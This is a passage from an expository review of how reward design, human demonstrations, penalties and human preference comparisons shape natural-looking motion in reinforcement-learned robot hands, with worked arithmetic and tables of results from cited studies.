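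Adapting the motion to the robot doesn't fully solve the problem. Tian and colleagues tested their adapted policies on three real hands, and 93 of 150 trials succeeded. About 7% of the trials failed because a joint reached its limit, and another 19% because the hand collided with the object. They also asked 100 volunteers and several AI models to score how well each policy suited its hardware. The full method scored highest, but a high score for fit evidently doesn't rule out joint problems.

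### Wear and energy

Most of the evidence on wear is anecdotal. While testing their block-turning policies on a real Allegro Hand, Handa and colleagues found that the cables between the finger joints could break or burn, and smoke once came out of the hand. They replaced cables, tightened screws and rested the hand for a few hours after every 10 to 15 trials. During most of the trials, the hand's thumb was worn out and had a loose wire, and they were surprised by how well the policies still worked.

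Handa and colleagues say that they have no rigorous experiments to support these notes. The hand broke down even though they considered its motion very gentle, so the breakages aren't evidence against odd or violent movement. OpenAI observed that its robot's most heavily loaded wrist joint broke most often, which is more suggestive, but this concerns load and not how the motion looked.

One of their precautions shows that a designer can make a motion gentler without making it more human. The controller smoothed each command by mixing it with earlier ones. By the end of training, each new command had a weight of 0.15, but the researchers lowered this to 0.1 on the real hand to protect the hardware. If the policy suddenly commands a new joint angle and holds it, the smoothed command covers about 80% of the change in ten steps with a weight of 0.15, and 65% with a weight of 0.1. With the lower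 weight, the finger moves less abruptly but may still be heading for a strange posture.

A human-like posture could also cause more wear than an odd one. In a simple electric motor, heat rises with the square of the torque. Suppose a finger has to press on an object with 5 newtons of force. Pressing with the fingertip, 10 cm from the base joint, takes 0.5 newton-metres of torque at that joint. Pressing with the middle of the finger, 5 cm from the joint, takes half the torque and produces a quarter of the heat. A fingertip pinch might therefore overheat the motor sooner than a clumsy-looking grip with the object deep in the hand.

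Odd motion is more clearly linked to energy use in legged robots. Escontrela and colleagues' four-legged robot used many times more energy with a vibrating gait than with a dog-like one. But Schumacher and colleagues found that some energy penalties made simulated walking less human. For robot hands, Tian and colleagues penalised power and Handa and colleagues penalised large commands, but both teams compared policies by task performance, not energy use.

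None of the hand experiments described here measured whether motions that people rate as natural cause less wear or use less energy, so a designer who objects to an odd grip because it will wear out the hand is guessing.

### Drops and robustness

Researchers have better data on robustness, but policies with more natural motion aren't always more robust. In the 2017 experiment, the policy with natural motion was also the more robust one. When the Allegro Hand turned a block, however, the slightly more natural policies were less robust, reaching fewer targets and sometimes getting stuck with the block in one position.

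In *Stable In-hand Manipulation with Finger Specific Multi-agent Shadow Reward*, Tao, Zhang and Zhang (2023) measured robustness without assessing how human the motion looked. They trained a simulated Shadow Hand to rotate a block or an egg. One policy had only a sparse reward. They note that such rewards can lead to unstable behaviour, such as crossing the fingers or holding an object by the fingertips. Another policy also had rewards for turning the object towards its target, keeping it near the centre of the palm and touching it in many places.

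The two policies failed in different ways over 1,000 attempts:

| Outcome | Sparse reward | Rewards for stability |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 921 | 886 |
| Stopped short, object still in the hand | 50 | 113 |
| Dropped the object | 29 | 1 |

The sparse reward gives the higher success rate, but a hand that stops short can try again, while a dropped object may break. If a drop is more than 2.25 times as bad as stopping short, the second policy is the better choice. That is almost certainly the case for glassware but may not be for a rubber ball.

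Tao and colleagues didn't report how often the fingers were crossed when the hand dropped something, so their results don't show that the odd posture caused the drops. The two policies also differed in both training method and reward. Still, counting drops gave a designer more useful information than asking whether the fingers looked right.

### How far naturalness can stand in

Judging motion by eye takes little effort, and an odd motion is a good reason to look more closely. A hand that shakes or snatches may be putting heavy loads on its motors and joints, and people may find it alarming. Smoothness matters for both reasons, so it's the part of naturalness most likely to satisfy several preferences at once.

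Human posture is a less reliable guide. People choose grips that suit their own strength, skin and joints, and the same grip may be harder or easier for a robot with motors instead of muscles. A human grip is more likely to work well on a robot hand that is closer to a human hand in these respects. A similar shape isn't enough, as shown by the hands in *DexMachina* that look human but have few motors.

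Whether strange motion is a fault also depends on what the robot is for. If it shakes hands or works beside people, natural-looking motion is useful even when strange motion would be just as safe, because people need to anticipate what the robot will do. In a closed factory cell, an odd grip is not a fault if it holds firmly, stays within the joint limits and doesn't damage the hand. If the grip overheats a motor, the fault is the overheating, which the designer can measure directly.

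## Whether human demonstrations specify the missing preferences

A designer who wants natural motion can have a person demonstrate it instead of describing it. Rajeswaran and colleagues thought that demonstrations supply what a shaped reward leaves out. If so, their effect should last, which depends on whether they change what is rewarded during training or only where training starts. The demonstrations also have to show what the person cared about, but people often move as they do because of their bodies or equipment, not because of what they prefer.

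### A pull that fades

In the 2017 experiment, the demonstrations never became part of the reward. After cloning them, Rajeswaran and colleagues used them only as a pull on each training update, and the weight of that pull shrank by 5% with every batch of practice. The table gives the share that remained when each policy had learned its task:

| Task | Batches needed | Share of the initial weight left |
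|---|---|---|
| Pen | 30 | 21% |
| Door | 42 | 12% |
| Relocation | 52 | 7% |
| Hammer | 55 | 6% |

(The algorithm also multiplied the weight by the largest advantage in the latest batch, so the actual pull fell less smoothly than this.)

If relocation training had continued for 880 batches, the number that training from scratch with the shaped reward needed, the demonstrations' remaining share would have been less than a billionth of a billionth. The updates would then depend only on the task reward, so human style could survive only if that reward didn't push the policy away from it.

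Even a very weak opposing pull from the task reward would eventually exceed the pull of the demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrations pull a finger towards a human posture, while the task reward pulls it the other way at a constant 1% of the demonstrations' initial strength. The demonstration pull drops below 1% at about batch 90, and the finger then starts moving towards the odd posture. DAPG learned every task well before batch 90. If the team stopped training soon after the tasks were learned, an opposing pull weaker than about 6% would have had little visible effect in the videos.

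The demonstrations therefore bias the learning without adding a preference to the reward, and further learning can undo a bias.

### Human motion as a permanent part of the reward

Other methods score human-like motion throughout training. *DexMachina* trains a pair of robot hands to move a hinged object, such as a waffle iron, along the path it took in a single human recording. The reward is a weighted sum:

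*r* = *λ*<sub>task</sub> *r*<sub>task</sub> + *λ*<sub>imi</sub> *r*<sub>imi</sub> + *λ*<sub>bc</sub> *r*<sub>bc</sub> + *λ*<sub>con</sub> *r*<sub>con</sub>

The task term measures how closely the object follows its recorded position, rotation and hinge angle. The other terms compare the robot's hands with the person's by the positions of points on the hands (*r*<sub>imi</sub>), the joint angles (*r*<sub>bc</sub>), and the places where each part of the hand touches the object (*r*<sub>con</sub>).

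At first, a simulated spring moves the object along its path, so the policy can practise the human motion without dropping it. The spring weakens only while all four rewards stay above set thresholds, and the hands gradually have to move the object themselves. The human-motion terms remain after the spring is gone, but their weights are much smaller than the task reward's. The policy can therefore depart from the recording wherever this helps it move the object.

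How far a policy departed from the human demonstration depended on the robot hand. In one recording, the person held up a notebook with the left hand and closed its cover with the right. A policy for the XHand learned to use its hands the same way. The policy for the Inspire Hand, which is smaller and has fewer motors, learned to steady the notebook and close the cover with both hands.

The wrists had less freedom because the policy could only add a limited correction to the recorded wrist path. This limit preserves part of the human motion regardless of the reward weights. In tests without the spring, tighter limits gave the best overall performance.

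These experiments are better evidence about task success than about motion style, because the scores measure how well the object followed its path, while the remarks on human-likeness come from watching the results. With the task reward alone, the policies fell short on the four longest recordings. Adding the human-motion terms helped on some of them, and adding the spring as well helped much more consistently.

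*DexMan* (Hsieh, Tu and colleagues, 2025) also keeps human motion in the reward, but its recordings are ordinary videos. A simulated humanoid robot receives reward for moving the object as in the video, for imitating the person's wrists and fingers, and for touching the object where the person did. The contact term pairs each point on the person's hand that comes close to the object with the nearest spot on the object's surface. The robot receives reward for bringing the same part of its hand to that spot, and more if the inside of the hand faces the object.

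The table shows how often the robot succeeded after learning from 50 real videos and from 50 videos that an AI model had generated:

| Reward | Real videos | Generated videos |
|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 27.4% | 39.0% |
| Without the object's path | 18.4% | 34.6% |
| Without contact | 7.2% | 7.8% |

Contact mattered most in the comparison. Positions estimated from video are noisy, so a policy may attempt impossible movements if it copies them strictly, or learn to avoid the object if it copies them loosely. The comparison didn't include a version without the imitation term, so it doesn't show how much that term contributes to human-like motion. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that their system prioritizes completing the task over moving naturally and that its motions deviate from the human ones.

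Including an imitation term in the reward therefore doesn't guarantee human-like motion, because the policy will still abandon it whenever the gain on the task is larger than the loss in imitation reward. In the relocation task, as with the wear penalty, a small bonus could make an idle finger curl but couldn't prevent a hasty snatch. The hand gains about 300 by arriving ten steps sooner. Over a 200-step attempt, the bonus for human-like motion would have to be at least 1.5 per step to offset that gain, and more if a snatch still earned part of the bonus.

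### Human motion built into the policy

In *Towards Affordance-Aware Robotic Dexterous Grasping with Human-like Priors*, Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) preserved human motion without a permanent reward for it. They first trained a network to make a simulated Shadow Hand reproduce about 2,200 recordings of human right hands. They then froze that network and trained a second one to output corrections, which they added to the first network's commands.

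The reward for the second network has no term for human-like motion. It penalises the hand's distance from the object and the object's distance from its goal, and it gives a bonus for success. It also penalises approaching parts that a hand shouldn't touch, such as a knife's blade.

To measure human-likeness, Zhao and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model to rate sequences of images, with higher scores for more human-like motion. The table covers objects from the training set and policies that received exact object positions. UniDexGrasp++ is an earlier grasping method:

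| Method | Success | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| No human pretraining, no penalty for unsuitable parts | 85.4% | 5.2 |
| Human pretraining | 87.9% | 8.2 |
| Human pretraining and the penalty | 89.2% | 8.6 |
| UniDexGrasp++ | 87.9% | 5.4 |

UniDexGrasp++ and the version with only human pretraining succeeded equally often, but their human-likeness scores differed widely. We would expect this if the task leaves the manner of grasping open, though it isn't proof, because two policies with the same success rate can have different returns. The frozen network also continued to supply human-like commands. The second network could learn to cancel them, but grasping successfully didn't require this if they already worked.

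The ratings should be read with some caution because the model's scores probably depended partly on where the hand held the object. For policies that relied on cameras, the penalty for touching unsuitable parts raised the score from 5.6 to 7.2 without any human pretraining. Similarly, a person who picks up a knife by its handle looks more sensible than one who grabs the blade, regardless of how smoothly each moves.

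### What longer training would show

If training continued well beyond the point of success, the explanations for odd motion would lead to different results:

| Cause of the odd motion | Demonstrations used only at the start | Human motion kept in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified reward | motion stays broadly human, but idle joints may drift at random | motion stays human, even with a small weight |
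| Misspecified reward | motion gets odder as the task return rises | motion settles at a compromise that depends on the weight |
| Search failure | motion stays human and keeps its higher return | motion stays human, and removing the term later changes little |

The middle column is more informative because a permanent reward can hide a conflict with the task. The experimenter would need to track return as well as posture to distinguish idle drift from a change that increases the reward.

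Existing results are mixed. When Tian and colleagues let their imitation reward fade, the robot replaced the human grip on a mug with one that suited its wider fingers. In Lee and colleagues' peg experiment, the pretrained grasps changed only slightly during later training. Whether a robot keeps the human motion it started with may therefore depend on how well that motion works on its hand.

### Preferences that a person never states

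A robot can copy a motion without being given the reason for it, but it needs the reason to decide which parts of the motion to keep when the object is new or its hand differs from the demonstrator's.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, study how a robot could work out such reasons. They note that a reward has to cover both what the robot should do and the much larger set of things it shouldn't. Designers easily forget the preferences about what it shouldn't do, because people's surroundings already satisfy them.

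In their example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. Someone who didn't care about it might well have knocked it over by now, so its condition is evidence that Alice wants it unbroken.

Their algorithm calculates how likely Alice would have been to leave the room in its present state under each of many possible rewards. It selects the reward that makes this state most probable and adds it to the one the designer wrote. In a small simulated room, a robot walked straight through the vase when it had only the written reward, but went around it when it had the combined reward.

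Demonstrations offer richer evidence of the same type because they show every step, not just the final state. If a person lowers a glass slowly when dropping it the last few centimetres would be quicker, they probably care about the impact.

The method failed in another version of the room, where the vase stood far from any sensible route for Alice but directly on the robot's route. The algorithm found almost no evidence that she cared about the vase, and the robot broke it.

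Suppose a careless Alice would break a vase in her path half the time, and a careful Alice never would. Finding the vase intact doubles the odds that she is careful. If a careless Alice would break a vase far from her path only 1% of the time, finding that vase intact multiplies the odds by 1.01.

Recordings of people's bare hands can't show that a robot hand should avoid overheating its motors, however many a designer collects. People have no motors in their fingers, so they never choose between a grip that overheats a motor and one that doesn't. For the same reason, the recordings can't show a preference for avoiding frayed cables or worn gears.

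The algorithm also inferred preferences that Alice may not have had. It gave carpets a small positive value because the usual paths to her door crossed them. In a room with a battery-powered toy train, it inferred both that she wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, since using up a battery is consistent with either preference. An algorithm could make the same mistake with recordings of human hands if every demonstrator happened to hold the hammer at the same height.

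The tests were deliberately simple. Shah and colleagues gave the algorithm a correct model of how each room worked and a hand-written list of features that Alice might care about. For a real robot hand, the designer would first have to decide whether that list should include contact force, finger posture or motor noise.

### Effort and accuracy in human movement

Human motion reflects preferences of a sort. Emanuel Todorov, who later co-wrote the 2017 robot hand paper, and Michael Jordan proposed in 2002 that the nervous system controls movement to keep both effort and error in the result low. Stronger muscle commands are also noisier, so a forceful movement takes more effort and is more likely to miss.

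Their theory also predicts which errors people will correct. Suppose the position of a fingertip depends on the sum of two joint angles, and a bump pushes one joint 2 degrees too far. If effort is the sum of the squared corrections, moving that joint back by 2 degrees takes 4 units of effort. Moving each joint back by 1 degree takes only 2 units and puts the fingertip in the same place. An efficient controller therefore corrects only the errors that affect the result, even if the hand ends up in a slightly different posture.

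Repeated demonstrations can reveal this pattern. If the two angles vary from one attempt to the next but their sum barely changes, the person is controlling the fingertip and letting the posture vary. A single recording can't show this, because every joint angle in it looks equally intentional. *DexMachina* uses one recording for each task and rewards the robot for matching all the joint angles, which may be one reason to give the joint-angle rewards small weights.

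The human costs also depend on the human body. Copying a person's posture doesn't transfer the compromise between effort and accuracy that produced it, and that compromise could call for a different posture on the robot.

### One motion, many possible rewards

The formal study of this problem is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) recount in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000 and recognised from the start that many rewards can explain the same behaviour. The extreme case is a reward of zero for everything, which makes every behaviour optimal.

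When a person carries a ball with the thumb and two fingers, the ring finger may curl in beside them. The person may find this posture comfortable or want to keep the finger from catching on something. They may also have no preference, since tendons partly link the ring finger to its neighbours and tend to bend it with them. A recording of the motion fits all three explanations, but only some of them give a reason to curl a robot's ring finger.

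How much a recording reveals depends on how the observer thinks people choose. If people always take the best action, their behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much. A common alternative assumes that people make mistakes, and that costly mistakes are rarer:

*P*(*a*) ∝ exp(*βQ*(*a*))

Here *Q*(*a*) is the expected return after action *a*, and *β* measures how consistently the person picks the better option. If someone chooses a pinch over a full grip 88% of the time, *β* times the difference in expected return is about 2. If this model is exactly right, we can recover from enough data a reward that ranks all policies correctly in the environment where the person acted.

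But the data don't determine *β* separately from the strength of the preference. A careful person with a mild preference for the pinch and a careless person with a strong one could both choose it 88% of the time. More generally, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how well they pursue it, even if the observer favours simple explanations. A demonstrator who fumbles a hammer might be clumsy and want a firm grip, or skilful and want to fumble. Everyone would choose the first explanation, but they would be relying on prior knowledge of people and hammers.

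Assumptions about people are therefore unavoidable. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that very small errors in the assumed model of human choice can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

This result shows what can happen, so typical errors may be smaller. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate also cite experiments from 2021 in which a more accurate model of human behaviour reduced the error in the inferred reward. They also note that the true reward matters less when the goal is only to imitate. *DexMachina* and *DexMan* don't try to infer a reward, and they can produce natural motion without identifying anyone's preferences, as long as copying the motion also works on the robot.

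### From a human hand to a robot hand

The problem becomes more serious when the hand changes. Suppose a person can pick up a glass with a light pinch, which slips 1% of the time, or with a full grip, which never slips and is worth 0.5. The table gives two possible rewards for the pinch:

| | Glass stays put | Glass slips | Average at 1% slips | Average at 2% slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A: slips don't matter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
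| Reward B: slips matter a lot | 2 | −98 | 1 | 0 |

With the human hand, the pinch is worth 1 on average under either reward, so the person pinches. Their occasional mistakes would also be equally frequent under both rewards, so no number of demonstrations with that hand and glass could distinguish the two.

A robot hand doing the same task might be slightly more slippery, so that its pinch slips 2% of the time. Under reward A it should still pinch, but under reward B the pinch is now worth 0, so it should use the full grip. A reward that fits the human's choices perfectly can thus lead to the wrong grip when the slip rate changes by one percentage point.

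In Skalse and Abate's formal treatment of this ambiguity, an observer can't detect a shift of reward between the possible outcomes of an action if the average reward stays the same. Changing the chances of those outcomes changes the average, so one remedy is to watch the person in several conditions, such as with a wet glass as well as a dry one. Research that Skalse and Abate cite shows that data from several environments reduce the ambiguity.

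Physical differences between hands cause trouble even without any inference. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DexMimicAnything*, recorded 40 hours of people turning and shifting objects in one hand. They adapted the motions to a robot hand with 20 motorised joints and tested several ways of reproducing them in simulation. The table covers objects from the training set:

| Method | Success | Average joint error | Average fingertip error |
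|---|---|---|---|
| Replay the adapted human motion | 0% | 0.7° | 1.9 mm |
| Trained policy that reacts to the object | 80.4% | 5.3° | 8.7 mm |

The closest copy of the human motion never succeeded. The trained policy departed from it by several degrees per joint, and some of this departure was presumably necessary to keep hold of the object. Even so, while the hand was holding an object, the policy could earn up to 6 of the 14 available reward points by matching the person's finger positions and joint angles.

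Yang and colleagues also compared their policy with one that tracked only the object's motion. That policy succeeded 32.6% of the time and adopted unnatural finger postures. The two systems used different robot hands and training methods, so the human recordings may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result fits the idea that human recordings supply information about the fingers that the object's path leaves out.

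Someone has to decide which features of the human motion to copy, and the best choice seems to change with the hand. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Using Contact Wrench Guidance From Human Demonstration*, compared two ways to reward contact. One rewards the robot for touching the object where the person did. The other rewards contacts that can push and twist the object in the same ways as the person's contacts, wherever they are. (A wrench, in this sense, is a combination of a force and a turning force.)

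The method compares the person's contacts with the robot's by sampling 512 directions, each a different mixture of pushing and twisting. For each direction, it calculates the strongest effect that each set of contacts could have. The reward is highest when the two sets of values nearly match.

Lifting the lid of a box shows the advantage of the wrench reward. The person pushes up from under the lid with a thumb. A robot finger on the edge of the lid may be only a centimetre away, and so earn a high score for position, but the wrench reward gives it a low score because it pushes sideways.

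On 60 tasks with a hand that has 22 motorised joints, the success rate was 93% with the wrench reward and 86% with the position reward. On 12 tasks with a humanoid robot that has three-fingered hands, the rates were 92.5% and 21.7%. The tasks and the rest of the robot also changed between the two tests, so the number of fingers may not be the only reason the gap widened. But it makes sense that positions suited to five fingers would be a poor guide for three.

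The wrench reward preserves what the person did to the object and lets the hand's posture change more freely. This may be the right preference to extract if the designer wants a firm hold, but it discards some of the recorded information that would help make the hand look human. However, Zhu and colleagues also keep a separate reward for imitating the hand.

The rest of the body can matter as well. In one failure that Hsieh and colleagues describe, a humanoid robot tried to lift a guitar like the person in a video. The person's arms were long enough to hold it easily. The robot was smaller, so imitating the person made its motion look stranger, leaving its arms in awkward positions with an unstable grip.

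### What recordings contain by accident

A designer can avoid some of the mismatch between human and robot bodies by having people steer the robot itself, as in the 2017 experiment. The operators see what the robot's fingers can do and adapt. But the steering equipment also affects the recorded motion.

Zhu and colleagues ran a small trial in which operators watched a demonstration and tried to reproduce it through a robot. The system didn't always preserve the finger positions the operators intended, especially when they opened their hands wide. The operators couldn't feel the object or control how hard each finger pressed, and the robot's fingers often hid the points of contact.

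With practice, operators could usually move a mixer or a waffle iron along roughly the right path, but their grasps were fragile and often failed after small errors in timing or force. The trial was informal, and Zhu and colleagues give no success rates, but it casts some doubt on Rajeswaran and colleagues' idea that policies inherit robustness from human strategies. People may lose some of that robustness when they work through a glove and a screen.

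Some unwanted features of demonstrations are harmless. Rajeswaran and colleagues added noise to their demonstrations that moved each motor command by up to 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. Nobody wanted the resulting tremor, but random errors in both directions largely cancel out when a policy learns the average action.

Other errors don't cancel out. Yang and colleagues found recordings in which mistakes in tracking, or in adapting the motion to the robot, made the hand pass through the object, which no policy can reproduce. Their training program dropped one-second segments on which the policy kept failing, up to 5% of all segments. Performance improved, particularly on unfamiliar objects.

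Slowness is harder to filter out because a robot can copy a slow demonstration. Demonstrators sometimes slow down on purpose while recording, as researchers did in an earlier study that Tao and colleagues mention. An observer who didn't know this could mistake the slowness for a strong preference for gentleness.

The size of the mistake can be surprising. Suppose a person moves their hand a distance *D* in time *T*, starting and ending at rest. They dislike delay, at a cost of *c* per second, and they dislike effort, at a cost of *w* times the squared acceleration added up over the movement. The cheapest movement of that duration has a total cost of:

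*cT* + 12*wD*²/*T*³

The best duration satisfies *T*⁴ = 36(*w*/*c*)*D*², so an observer can calculate the person's relative dislike of effort from the time they took:

*w*/*c* = *T*⁴/(36*D*²)

If a lag in the equipment makes the operator take twice as long, the observer will overestimate *w*/*c* by a factor of 2⁴, or 16. A robot with that reward would move at half the person's natural speed even without the lag.

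Whether the robot keeps a demonstrator's accidental slowness depends on how the method uses the demonstrations. If they provide only a starting point, a reward for finishing sooner will gradually speed the robot up. *DexMachina* instead compares the robot at each moment with the same moment in the recording, so a slow recording produces a slow robot however long training lasts. A designer who wants to keep the person's style has to remove the slowness before training, for example by speeding up the recording and checking that the object still stays in the hand.

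## Stating the missing preferences through penalties or human comparisons

A demonstration records a person's body, equipment and pace as well as their preferences. A designer can avoid this by stating preferences about the robot hand directly, either by penalizing things like effort or sudden movement in the reward, or by showing people videos of the robot and asking which motion they prefer. Both methods suit skills that are hard to demonstrate, such as turning an object within the hand. Reinforcement learning in simulation is still the usual way to train these skills, according to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026).

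### What published rewards penalise

Abuelsamen read the papers on 21 methods of turning an object in the hand, along with the released code where possible. About half of the rewards penalise effort, and about half penalise the object's speed. The rewards have between one and ten terms.

Three methods score the contact between hand and object. One distinguishes good fingertip contacts from bad ones, another rewards a margin of safety against slipping, and the third rewards matching a commanded grip force. A fourth method penalizes contact between the object and the table.

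None of the policies' rewards penalises interpenetration, the overlap of two solid bodies in the simulator. Simulators calculate contact only approximately, so a fingertip that presses hard can sink slightly into an object. A policy could learn a grip that works only because of this overlap. Penalising it would mainly compensate for the simulator's inaccuracy, but could also remove some odd grips.

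Choosing a limit for the overlap is harder than measuring it. Abuelsamen points out that NVIDIA's benchmark code already calculates the overlap for assembly tasks and reduces the reward as the depth approaches a millimetre. But in one set of recorded human grasps, the hand overlaps the object by 3.25 mm on average, so a limit of 1 mm would rule out a typical human grasp.

A penalty described in a paper may also have had no effect on training. Three of the 21 methods have a term in their code whose weight is zero in every released configuration. In one of these, a pen-spinning system, the term penalizes large actions. Across the whole survey, Abuelsamen could read the released code for 63 papers, and in eight cases the code and the paper give different values or terms.

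One of the eight is the block-turning experiment by Handa and colleagues. Their paper gives a weight of −0.25 for the penalty on sudden changes of command. The released settings give −0.2 for policies trained with automatically widened physics ranges and −0.01 for those with hand-set ranges. Handa and colleagues thought their best policy with hand-set ranges moved slightly more smoothly than the others. If the released settings match the experiment, that policy's penalty weight was one-twentieth of the weight used with automatically widened ranges, so its smoothness must have come from something else. However, Abuelsamen warns that released settings are often not the ones used for a paper's results.

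### How a penalty can stop a hand from learning

The weight of a penalty matters, and so does when training applies it. Qi, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *General In-Hand Object Rotation with Vision and Touch*, trained an Allegro Hand to keep turning an object about a chosen axis with its fingertips. Their system is called RotateIt. The main reward is the object's speed about that axis in radians per second, up to a limit of 0.5. Other terms penalise:

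- rotation about any other axis
- sideways or vertical movement of the object
- motor torque
- energy use
- joint angles far from those at the start.

The last penalty applies directly to posture. It now lowers the reward at every step that an idle finger is straightened out, even if the finger never touches the object. The preferred posture comes from a starting grasp that the researchers chose, with random changes of up to 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees) in each joint.

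Without a penalty on off-axis rotation, the object turned unstably about two of the three axes. When Qi and colleagues applied the penalty at full strength from the start, the hand learned only to hold the object still. They solved this by starting the penalty's weight at zero and raising it steadily to 0.1.

Rough arithmetic suggests why this worked. Suppose an untrained hand jostles the object so that it turns at 0.3 radians per second, as often backwards as forwards, and wobbles off-axis at the same speed. The rotation reward averages zero, but the wobble incurs a penalty of 0.03 at every step. Holding the object still incurs no penalty, so the easiest improvement is to stop moving.

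The same wobble penalty is minor for a trained hand. Based on the results Qi and colleagues report for one axis, their best simulated policy received about 0.40 per step for rotation and lost about 0.035 to the penalty, or about 9% of its rotation reward. For the untrained hand, the penalty exceeded the average rotation reward.

The policy therefore held the object still because training failed to find a better one. Both schedules end with the same reward, under which turning the object earns far more than holding it, at least before the smaller penalties are subtracted. Raising the penalty gradually doesn't change which policy is best under the final reward, but it lets training find a working motion before having to refine it.

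*ViserDex* (Bhardwaj, Wilder-Smith and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to turn objects such as a rubber duck and a tablet bottle to target orientations. The reward includes penalties that encourage smooth actions, and these grow as the policy reaches more targets in a row. Training also adds longer delays to the motor commands and allows less time for each target. On a real Allegro Hand, the finished system averaged more than 25 successes in a row.

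Abuelsamen reports that training failed completely without the part of the schedule that adjusts the penalties. If that version applied full penalties from the start, it failed for much the same reason as the early RotateIt policies. Schumacher and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they gave simulated walkers a strong effort penalty from the start.

The RotateIt penalty applies to the object's motion, so it doesn't show that a penalty can make fingers look natural. Qi and colleagues describe the way the fingers take turns letting go and gripping again as natural, but they didn't ask anyone to rate it.

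### Asking people to choose between videos

A designer can easily write a penalty for torque, because the simulator calculates torque at every step. It's much harder to write a formula for plausible-looking hand motion, but most people can watch two hands and say which one moves more like a person's.

In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) used such judgements to train simulated Shadow Hands. They started with 20 tasks, nearly all for two hands, such as passing an object from one hand to the other, twisting off a bottle cap and pulling the cap off a pen. The original rewards depended on the object's position and, in some tasks, each hand's distance from the place it should grasp. They also penalised large commands. With these rewards, the hands still twisted their fingers together or stretched them too far.

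The method repeats five steps:

1. Train ten policies for each task, with an extra term that discourages each policy from copying the actions of earlier ones.
2. Record videos of the policies.
3. Show five people about 1,000 pairs of videos, each pair from the same task. They choose the more human-like motion or answer "not sure".
4. Train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict their choices.
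5. Train the policies further on the task reward plus the reward model's score.

Ding and colleagues went through this cycle four times. In the first round, they kept only versions of the policies that visibly completed the task, so people mostly compared successful motions. They dropped three tasks that were too difficult for the policies, leaving 17. People didn't have to wear a glove or steer a robot. Each comparison took 10 to 20 seconds, so a round needed about three to six hours of human work.

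For each pair, the reward model's training minimises this loss:

*L* = −log *σ*(*R*₁ − *R*₂), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*))

*R*₁ is the model's score for the motion that the person preferred, and *R*₂ is its score for the other one. The function *σ* converts the difference into a predicted probability that the person would make this choice:

| Score of the preferred motion | Predicted probability of the person's choice | Loss |
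|---|---|---|
| 1 lower than the other | 27% | 1.31 |
| equal | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 higher than the other | 73% | 0.31 |

Training therefore raises the scores of motions that people chose and lowers the scores of those they rejected. Like the model of human choice used in inverse reinforcement learning, the formula assumes that people sometimes choose the worse motion, but do so less often when the difference between the motions is large.

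The reward model receives only eight frames of a video at a time, covering about a third of a second, and each window gets the same label as the entire motion. If a motion lost a comparison because a finger twisted at the end, the ordinary movement before it is also labeled bad. Such errors should partly average out over many comparisons, but the model can't learn preferences about anything that takes longer than a third of a second to see.

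It also receives only the joint angles and finger commands of one hand, with no information about the object, the wrist's path through space or the contact forces. One model can therefore score every task, including new ones, but it can't distinguish a finger that sticks out for no reason from one that is pushing something.

The policies then train on a combined reward:

*r* = *r*<sub>task</sub> + *αcR*

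Here *R* is the reward model's score, which lies between −1 and 1, and *c* is the average size of the task reward so far. In one set of tests *α* was 0.2, so the score could add or subtract up to a fifth of the average task reward. Because *c* is small when task rewards are low, the score has little effect at first and more as the hand improves, much like the gradual penalties in *ViserDex*.

Ding and colleagues also tried a formula common in training language models, which replaces the task reward with the reward model's score and a penalty for departing from the original policy. The hands scored high for human-likeness but did the tasks badly, since the reward model had no information about the object and couldn't reward moving it to the right place.

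### What the labellers preferred

To test the result, people compared the tuned policies with the original ones in 500 trials for each row of this table:

| Comparison | Preferred tuned policy | Preferred original | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one round | 25.1% | 22.2% | 52.7% |
| After four rounds | 35.7% | 13.4% | 50.9% |
| Four tasks not used to train the reward model | 24.9% | 13.0% | 62.1% |

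One round made no clear difference, since the gap of 2.9 percentage points was about one standard error. After four rounds the gap was 22.3 points, more than seven standard errors if the trials were independent. When people expressed a preference, they chose the tuned policy 73% of the time. The preference was weaker but still clear on the four new tasks, so the reward model had learned something about hands that wasn't specific to the original tasks.

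People were unsure in about half of the trials, even after four rounds. Ding and colleagues had asked them to choose only when they saw a significant difference, so many of the changes were probably subtle.

The main weakness of the test is that the five people who trained the reward model also judged the final policies. The results show that the method learned what these five people liked. Other people might have different ideas of human-like motion, and even the five sometimes disagreed. The handshake study by Christen and colleagues, which had 116 observers, is a better example of how to evaluate the policies.

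The size of the effect also varied by task. The table shows five of the 17:

| Task | Preferred tuned policy | Preferred original | Original success rate | Tuned success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the cap off a pen | 74% | 0% | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Pass an object between hands | 55% | 3% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Push a block | 48% | 7% | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Twist off a bottle cap | 43% | 14% | 0.63 | 0.58 |
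| Grasp and place an object | 26% | 29% | 0.82 | 0.61 |

With only about 30 trials for each task, small differences in preference could be due to chance. But the results for the pen and for passing an object are too large to plausibly be due to chance.

Ding and colleagues also used a real Shadow Hand for the pen task and for pushing a cube to a target. The tuned policies moved more smoothly and performed both tasks better. But the researchers show only two trials of each policy on each task, and they caution that tuning won't always improve success.

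### What the cost in success says about ties

The average success rate over the 17 tasks fell from 0.55 to 0.47. If natural and odd motions had exactly equal returns, a policy could become more natural without losing any task reward. The drop therefore seems to be evidence that the returns are not exactly equal, but there are several reasons not to rely on it.

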